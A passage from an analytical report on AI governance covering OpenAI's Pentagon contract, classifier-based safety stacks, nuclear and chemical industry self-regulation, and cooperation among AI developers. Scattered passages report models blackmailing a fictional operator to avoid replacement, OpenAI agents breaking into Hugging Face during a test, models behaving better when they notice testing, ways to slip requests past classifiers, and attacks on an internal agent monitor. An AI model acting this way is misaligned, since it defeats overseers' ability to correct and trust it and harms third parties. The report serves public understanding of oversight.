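OpenAI could therefore have secured today's limits by listing the forbidden uses without citing legal authorities or trying to freeze any law. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) says vendors can negotiate such restrictions and calls this basic procurement law. Anthropic had asked for such limits. Freezing today's law would not have helped much with purchased data, because the government can already buy it.

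OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman explains that this right has practical limits, because the forbidden use would already have happened by the time OpenAI left. A developer's remedies also depend on the type of contract. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company with a complaint usually has to keep working and claim money later. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was an "other transaction", a flexible deal outside the usual procurement rules, and OpenAI's agreement from the same round was probably one too. In such a deal, a developer has only the remedies it negotiated.

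### What OpenAI could see for itself

OpenAI trusts its technical safeguards more than the agreement's clauses. Those safeguards are the strongest part of its case, because Anthropic had no technical way to see what the military asked Claude to do.

In a cloud-only deployment, the model runs in a data centre and users send it requests over a network. OpenAI did not agree to install it on "edge" devices, such as a computer aboard a drone. A drone that depends on a distant server stops receiving instructions when an enemy jams its connection, so the model is poorly suited to piloting an autonomous weapon under this arrangement. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send the coordinates to weapons elsewhere, so OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment seems too strong when the connection is reliable.

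Keeping the model in the cloud gives OpenAI a place to run its safety stack, but doesn't detect anything by itself. The stack is the set of safeguards on a model in use, such as training that makes the model refuse some requests, and classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for forbidden content. A classifier could catch an officer who asks the model to trace a named American. It would probably miss the request if the officer split it into small steps, or gave the model a file of phone numbers with no sign of who owned them.

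A classifier that reads only the text cannot detect some violations. If an officer asks for a ranked list of targets, the request looks the same whether three people will study the list or a computer will pass it straight to a missile battery. It also cannot tell whether human reviewers will check the list carefully. Laperruque mentions Israel's Lavender system, whose operators sometimes spent less than a minute on a target that the software had suggested.

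OpenAI promises that engineers will work alongside government staff and that safety researchers will be "in the loop", all with security clearances. An engineer at a military headquarters might hear what an operation is for and see whether anyone checks the model's answers. But a few engineers can watch only a small part of the work, and they may become loyal to the colleagues they help every day. Secrecy law may also stop them from telling uncleared executives what they have seen, a difficulty Microsoft also faced with its staff in Israel. Altman told employees at a company meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions", so an engineer who objects may have to take the matter to OpenAI's management.

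Tillipman (2026) argues in a law school paper that OpenAI's control of the servers and the safety stack may restrict the Pentagon more than Anthropic's contract terms would have. If so, the Pentagon accepted tighter restrictions from OpenAI than the ones it rejected from Anthropic. She says the Pentagon made this choice because OpenAI's arrangement removed the risk that a supplier would disable the model during an operation. That explanation fits the wording of the clauses better than the technology, because a company that runs classifiers on every request can block any request at any time.

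The two sides may have put off resolving this conflict. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, but Hegseth's January memo told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman asks which would prevail if a classifier blocked a lawful request. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI would have the best models and the government would want to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He was relying on OpenAI's commercial position, which a better model from a more compliant rival could weaken. The D.C. Circuit has since made that reliance riskier by treating trained refusals as possible evidence of a supply chain risk.

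Nobody outside OpenAI and the government can check whether the safety stack is running on the classified network, what it blocks, or how often the Pentagon has asked OpenAI to loosen it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the cleared researchers see a representative sample of requests or only the ones officers choose to show them. The Intercept complained in *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) that the public had to take the word of OpenAI and Hegseth. A cleared auditor, like the one Microsoft could have used for Unit 8200's archive, could confirm the basic facts, but OpenAI has not announced one.

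### The contract papers

In September 2026, more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's contract papers with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI became public after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes a closer relationship than a software sale. The four developers agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions, threats and plans. Such briefings make a developer more useful to the Pentagon but also more responsible, because it will struggle to claim later that it didn't know about the missions.

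OpenAI's amendment of 27 February confirms that its engineers will work inside the military, and it allows the Pentagon to send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which might show how much OpenAI can see, but the government blacked out all of it. The documents from Google and xAI have no such section, though their classified agreements, which The Intercept was still waiting for, might.

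The biggest dispute concerns a clause in version P00003 of OpenAI's contract. The clause called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February agreeing to that version. OpenAI says that the released text was an earlier draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase before signing.

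The government's account changed within hours. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed contract. After The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation, and days later said the text was not the final version. The lawyer promised the "correct document" but gave no date, and the government does not appear to have released it since.

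| Text | Date | Status | What the public can read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P00003 with "minimal refusal rates" | Before 27 February 2026 | A draft, according to OpenAI and the Pentagon, though the request asked only for final contracts | The disputed phrase |
| Signature document for P00003 | 6 February 2026 | Signed by both sides | That they agreed to a version with this number |
| Amendment for classified networks | 27 February 2026 | Signed | The clause on embedded engineers, but nothing under "System Oversight" or the mission models heading |
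| Additions on surveillance | 2 March 2026 | Agreed, but not formally signed when Axios reported them | The two sentences that OpenAI published |

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because a draft and a final version can have the same number and the Pentagon's handling of the request was clearly confused. But the released evidence does not prove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract, which is a narrower denial than OpenAI's claim that it never agreed to the phrase. The February amendment has the same heading about mission models, and the government could settle much of the question by releasing the text under that heading.

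Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few safeguards or none. It may have meant something milder. Ordinary ChatGPT declines to rank targets for air strikes, and a military customer could want a model that does this lawful work but still refuses to spy on Americans. Even by OpenAI's account, though, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, as one would expect from Hegseth's memo.

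### The agreements of 1 May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and the start-up Reflection. Some reports that day, such as SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026), omitted Oracle and listed seven. The Pentagon said the agreements covered "lawful operational use" and released almost nothing else about their terms.

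OpenAI had wanted the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to everyone, but the little that is known about Google's deal suggests that the Pentagon did not do so, or that Google accepted weaker terms. OpenAI says it can keep its safety filters even if they block a lawful use, while Google reportedly cannot. If both accounts are right, the two companies did not even share a position on the safeguard that OpenAI considers most important.

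On 6 July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical. She wanted to know whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies terms that it had refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's contract in May was still the one the company had described in February. She also asked whether the agreements allowed incidental surveillance of Americans, whether the Pentagon used AI to analyse bulk data about them, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model.

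She set a deadline of 20 July and complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details after earlier requests, including her own letter in March. The papers released in September left most of these questions open. A developer considering the same deal cannot easily learn what terms its competitors obtained if even a senator cannot find out whether OpenAI's have changed since February.

### Users, protesters and staff

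The public reacted quickly. EFF cites early reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate after the announcement. A boycott helped push Claude to first place in Apple's App Store, according to Tillipman, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. On 6 March, protesters displayed "killer robots" near the Capitol in Washington.

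The jump in uninstalls may have involved a small share of users. If one user in a thousand normally deletes an app on a given day, four times that rate is four in a thousand. The uninstall figure also covers only the first days, and no published figures show how many users OpenAI lost in total or how many came back. There seems to be no count of employees who resigned over the deal, so its lasting effect on OpenAI's staff is unknown.

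The criticism changed the agreement. OpenAI obtained the sentence on purchased data within three days of announcing the deal, which Tillipman attributes to the backlash and not to any legal review. OpenAI's critics got better wording, but the contract continued, unlike the Maven contract, which Google gave up under pressure from its employees. OpenAI appeared on the Pentagon's list of suppliers on 1 May and repeated its three exclusions in a statement of principles in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still cited that statement as the company's position in late November.

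## Cooperation among rivals in the nuclear and chemical industries

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident threatened all American electric utilities, so they could not gain from each other's trouble as OpenAI did when it took on classified work within hours of Anthropic refusing the Pentagon's terms. Later in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Ten years later, American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care for a similar reason, but with much weaker checks.

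### Why one accident threatened every utility

The accident released little radiation but badly damaged public trust in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stopped issuing new operating licences for months and ordered costly changes at existing plants. Federal law also required every reactor owner to help pay if the damage from an accident exceeded the operator's insurance. A careful utility could therefore lose a great deal because another utility, hundreds of miles away, was careless.

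The utilities had also failed to learn from each other. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there recovered in time, but nobody passed a clear warning to Three Mile Island. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the presidential commission on the accident recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence".

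Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe what followed. As the title suggests, a good operator could not protect itself by shunning a bad one, because the public and the NRC would hold an accident at the bad one's plant against both. It was safer to belong to the same body as the bad operator and have the right to inspect its plant.

### How the institute works

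All companies that operate or build commercial nuclear plants in the United States have belonged to INPO since its founding. A team of 15 to 20 INPO staff and employees of rival utilities visits each plant about every two years, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The team examines maintenance and radiation protection, assesses the managers, and watches operators handle simulated emergencies. In 2006, utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, who could then take good ideas back to their employers.

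At the end of the visit, INPO privately gives the utility's chief executive a rating for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin). In the 1980s, INPO's president also showed every plant's rating to the chief executives at their annual meeting, so the head of a badly run utility had to sit among peers who knew its ratings.

INPO cannot fine anyone. If a utility ignores its findings, INPO can press the chief executive, then go to the board of directors, and finally suspend the company's membership. As of 2007 it had never suspended a member, but suspension would make it harder for the company to buy insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement power. It reads INPO's reports and considers whether a plant's problems affect its insurability.

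The NRC has the legal power that INPO lacks. GAO found that NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not keep copies or base enforcement on them. INPO argued that publishing the reports would make plant staff less candid and encourage utilities to aim for the legal minimum. This is a sensible reason for confidentiality, but it left the public less informed. About a dozen times in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry in confidence. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway.

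INPO usually keeps its assessments of members confidential. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by the management scholars King and Lenox, reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut. The paper quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

### Peach Bottom

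The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how slowly private pressure can work. According to the *Peach Bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984 and described the problems as long-standing. The following year, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls.

The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problem. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the reactors shut down after learning that control-room staff were sleeping on duty. In January 1988, INPO's president sent the company a scathing letter blaming its top management, and the company's chairman and president both left soon after. The reactors did not restart until 1989.

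INPO's inspectors had identified the decline more than two years before the shutdown. But their confidential warnings did not persuade the company's managers to act, and people living near the plant did not know about them. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the NRC had closed the reactors and the company was losing money every day.

### The safety record

In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it would have made at full power all year, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. INPO reported that by 2007 the median plant produced more than 91% and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven.

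INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, equipment improved, and owners closed some of their worst plants. Every utility joined INPO at once, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, that this makes such programmes hard to evaluate. INPO's Jeff Place said in an American Nuclear Society interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), that the utilities' teams deserve "the bulk of the credit".

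Some of the figures also measure reliability more than safety. A plant that runs all year makes more money but isn't necessarily less likely to melt down. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed a weak safety culture and made every American plant study the case, but INPO and the NRC had visited the plant for years without catching the corrosion.

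Rees considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. His interviews are good evidence that INPO changed how utilities ran their plants, but interviews cannot measure how much the risk of a meltdown fell.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry was already falling, and it dropped from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded in 1989 with the Responsible Care programme, which all its members had to adopt.

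The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the codes, but it never had.

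King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the toxic emissions reports that the facilities filed with the federal government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, dividing the pounds released by the size of spill that requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released one pound of arsenic and 100 pounds of the alcohol would score 1 for the arsenic plus 0.02 for the alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each facility's score from its size and line of business, and counted it as dirty if its actual score was higher.

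Large firms, well-known firms, and firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Relative to their sectors, members improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members did not cut theirs any faster after 1990 than before, while other firms did.

The slower improvement was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. That test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care reduced emissions and weaker reason to think it increased them.

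### Joining for cover

If people living near a chemical plant can find out whether its owner belongs to Responsible Care, but not how well it controls its emissions, they may trust all members equally. A dirty member can then share the trust that clean members have earned, just by signing the codes and filling in a form. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". Membership is also a kind of insurance, because a company can cite it after an accident as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Regulators seem to have rewarded membership too. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones.

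This cover depends on weak admission checks and weak audits. Dirty firms would have had to improve to join if the association had checked applicants, or to stay if it had inspected members. A careful company that joins a body with neither check lends some of its good reputation to companies that have not earned it.

Dirty firms may also join in good faith because they have the most to learn. Keeping them out would leave the most dangerous companies without help, and their accidents would still hurt the careful ones. INPO's members also include weak plants, but it inspects them. An association can therefore admit poor performers safely if it checks what they do after joining.

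Dirtier firms were more likely to join, so a simple comparison of members and non-members can mislead. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs the whole company less. If the company joins as a result, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana.

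They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants, while average pollution was falling by 4% a year. The method fails if cleaning up one plant makes it cheaper to clean up the company's others. The working paper, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no reduction and only sometimes an increase, of 7–9%. The evidence that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it raised it.

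The same economists found a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. One likely reason membership reduced accidents is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Members would have had good reason to use advice on preventing accidents even if nobody checked.

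### The certification requirement

In 2002, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

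The auditors certify management systems, not levels of pollution. A company must show that it sets environmental goals and reviews its progress, but it can choose modest goals. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically detectable effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that hiring an outside auditor achieves little if the auditor doesn't check the outcomes that certification is meant to improve.

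Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's view that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from governments or campaign groups. The nuclear and chemical industries' arrangements differ in both respects.

| | INPO | Responsible Care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admission | Every company that runs a nuclear plant belongs | The trade association's members must take part, but most chemical firms stay outside |
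| Inspection | Teams that include rivals' staff visit about every two years | Self-assessment at first, then outside audits of management systems |
| Sanctions | Private ratings, pressure on the board, and suspension, which would limit insurance | Expulsion, with no link to insurance in the programme's rules |
| Outside enforcement | The NRC can shut a plant | Regulators enforce pollution law but not the codes |

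When these accounts were written, INPO had never suspended a member, and the chemical association had never expelled one for breaking the codes. The threat was more credible at INPO because a utility could not run a reactor without insurance or the NRC's approval, while a chemical company could leave its association and keep making chemicals.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

In 1979, most American utilities were regional monopolies, so a utility could share a better maintenance procedure with another without losing sales. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. A developer that tells its rivals how it discovered a dangerous capability may also show them how to build a more powerful model.

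A scandal at one AI developer can also help another, as the boycott of ChatGPT helped Anthropic. Developers would become hostages of each other only if an accident were bad enough to turn the public or the government against AI companies in general.

Rival firms can cooperate on safety. By 2007, deregulation had made utilities compete in some areas, but they still shared safety information through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose members promise not to use it for commercial advantage. However, the utilities had formed this habit before they became competitors. Chemical companies are a closer match for AI developers because they competed from the start, and their programme has a weaker record than INPO's.

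The utilities also had a regulator, the NRC, that could close any of their plants. A voluntary body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded in 2023, has no comparable regulator to back it. INPO's inspectors could draw on long experience of what a well-run reactor looks like, while AI researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model is safe.

A different risk is that large AI developers could use an association with INPO's powers to write safety rules that a start-up cannot afford to follow. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, complains that the big utilities control INPO and have little wish to welcome new competitors. Competition law limits how far companies can punish a rival for breaking a joint agreement, which protects newcomers but also makes it harder for an industry to discipline its worst members. The utilities avoided much of this difficulty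 because the NRC, not a competitor, ordered the shutdowns.

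## Cooperation among rival AI developers

AI developers cooperate most readily when they have to give up the least. They warn each other about attacks on their models, and two have tested each other's products. Anthropic has also given some competitors early access to a dangerous capability so that they could defend against it. Developers have found it much harder to agree to hold back, partly because such an agreement could be illegal under American law.

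### Sharing warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In testimony to Congress, the forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), still counted only those six members, so xAI was not a member.

In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share certain kinds of information with each other. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three:

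- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, and signs of who is behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer networks or act on its own.

Developers can share the first two kinds of information without helping their competitors get ahead. They train their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak that works on Claude may well work on Gemini, and Anthropic loses nothing by telling Google about it. Anthropic gives up more if it tells Google that an unreleased model can suddenly do something dangerous, because that also reveals how advanced its models are.

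The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published a year into the agreement, is consistent with this. It reports that members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but gives no example of a member warning the others about a dangerous capability. It also gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings the members exchanged. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still wanted clearer legal protections for companies that share.

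The members have also used the Forum to protect their revenue. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer collects many answers from an existing model and trains a cheaper one to imitate them. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports that US authorities estimate the practice costs American developers billions of dollars a year.

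Sharing information helps AI developers detect model copying because someone copying a model can spread requests over hundreds of accounts at several companies, so that no single account looks unusual. If Anthropic tells OpenAI which payment details and network addresses a suspicious group used, OpenAI can search for the same ones. There is also a safety reason to share, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But the companies would have good reason to share even if they cared only about money, so their sharing is weak evidence of how they would behave when safety reduces their sales.

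### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and in August both published the results. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3 and o4-mini.

All six models were already on sale. Each company used the other's ordinary developer interface, and each relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Neither company shared its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its training data or anything unreleased.

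The results showed weaknesses in both companies' models. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but gave more false answers. The Claude models were best at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to override them, but o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were far too willing to help simulated users with drugs, weapons and planned attacks. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree, and models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator who was about to replace them.

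Some of these models were already outdated when the companies published, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month. Each company also knew better how to get good results from its own models than from its rival's, so small differences in the scores mean little. The scenarios were artificial, and each company decided for itself what to publish.

Outside researchers could have run most of these tests on the public models. The exercise added each company's private test sets, relaxed safeguards, and a rival with the expertise to find faults and a motive that a company checking its own product lacks. It required little sacrifice from the companies beyond some embarrassment, so it is easy to repeat. But it could not show how either company behaved while training a model or using it internally.

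The cooperation also did not depend on good relations. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking Anthropic's terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. Two companies that distrust each other can cooperate on a narrow task if each knows exactly what the other will receive.

### Project Glasswing

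Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it shared Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding software flaws brought the company back into talks with the White House. Mythos could also write programs to exploit those flaws, so Anthropic did not put it on general sale, where attackers could have used it before anyone fixed them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model first to organisations that could fix the flaws.

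The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software that much of the internet runs on. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million worth of free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

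Anthropic chose the launch partners mainly by what they were responsible for. A flaw in Google's browser would expose billions of people, and Google would have to fix it regardless of what Anthropic thinks of the company. This rule is sensible when the aim is to repair software, but it doesn't assess whether a partner has behaved well. OpenAI, the competitor Anthropic distrusts most, was not among the launch partners.

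The members were to use the model for defensive security work and, as far as they could, share what they learned. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. Its announcement stated these purposes but did not include the contract, so the public could not see what would happen to a member that misused the model. Defence and attack also begin with the same step, finding the flaw. The more reliable control was that members used the model over a network and did not receive a copy, so Anthropic could cut a member off, which it could not do to the Pentagon.

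Glasswing is weaker evidence of cooperation between rivals than its list of participants suggests. Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic, but they also own shares in it and sell its models through their cloud services. Anthropic also gained from the project, which advertised the model to the company's richest potential customers.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI defined AGI roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and feared that the last stage of developing it would become a race with no time for safety. A typical trigger for the promise might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

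Cooperation between rival developers can make safety testing more likely. Suppose one developer is six months ahead and wants to spend four of those months on safety tests. If its closest rival keeps racing, the tests will use up most of its lead, and it will be tempted to skip them. If the rival stops and lends its researchers, the leader can run the tests without losing its lead.

OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a rival project and start assisting it if that project is close to building AGI first, shares the right values and takes safety seriously. This gives rivals almost nothing to rely on, because OpenAI alone decides whether a project qualifies and there is no agreed test. A company can nearly always find fault with a competitor on at least one of these conditions. OpenAI also now has investors who paid for a company that would compete. The Charter was still on its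 website in early 2026, but OpenAI has not announced that any rival met the conditions, and in February it took over work that Anthropic had lost for insisting on limits.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In July 2026, during a security test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That month, senior employees of several developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally and asked the government to support a global effort.

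On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that developers admit independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, the only one it could carry out alone. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (as xAI is now called) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces Altman's post, in which he endorsed evaluators with "employee-like access" and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

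Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the access matters. Outsiders used to test only the finished model, shortly before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went wrong much earlier, inside OpenAI, so no such test would have caught them. Many risks also depend on the company around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use. A capable model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo hoped to be hired for this kind of work, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

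### What Anthropic and OpenAI delivered

A month after the essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

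Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. It published one review on 20 October, about the danger of Claude misbehaving in high-stakes settings, and another on 5 November, about AI that does AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya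 Cotra of METR added that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy.

METR was clearly free to reach unwelcome conclusions, since no company would choose to publish this as an advertisement. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, along with some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk, so readers had to trust METR for much of the reasoning behind its conclusion.

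OpenAI took two months to name four organisations that would work inside the company. It announced them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the organisations' tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
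| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks on site |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction or a refusal to confirm weakens its report.

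An NPR story, reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, adds that employees outside an approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo until Apollo informs OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. These restrictions matter because outsiders who don't know what went wrong usually need an employee to tell them where to look.

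OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The lack of standards is a fair point, and a limited pilot is a reasonable way to start, but it is less than Altman promised. OpenAI had also let outsiders find embarrassing faults before. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

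### The White House accord and the planned standards body

On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists its four commitments: each company should monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee that monitoring, have an outsider assess it, and appoint a board committee to receive both sets of findings.

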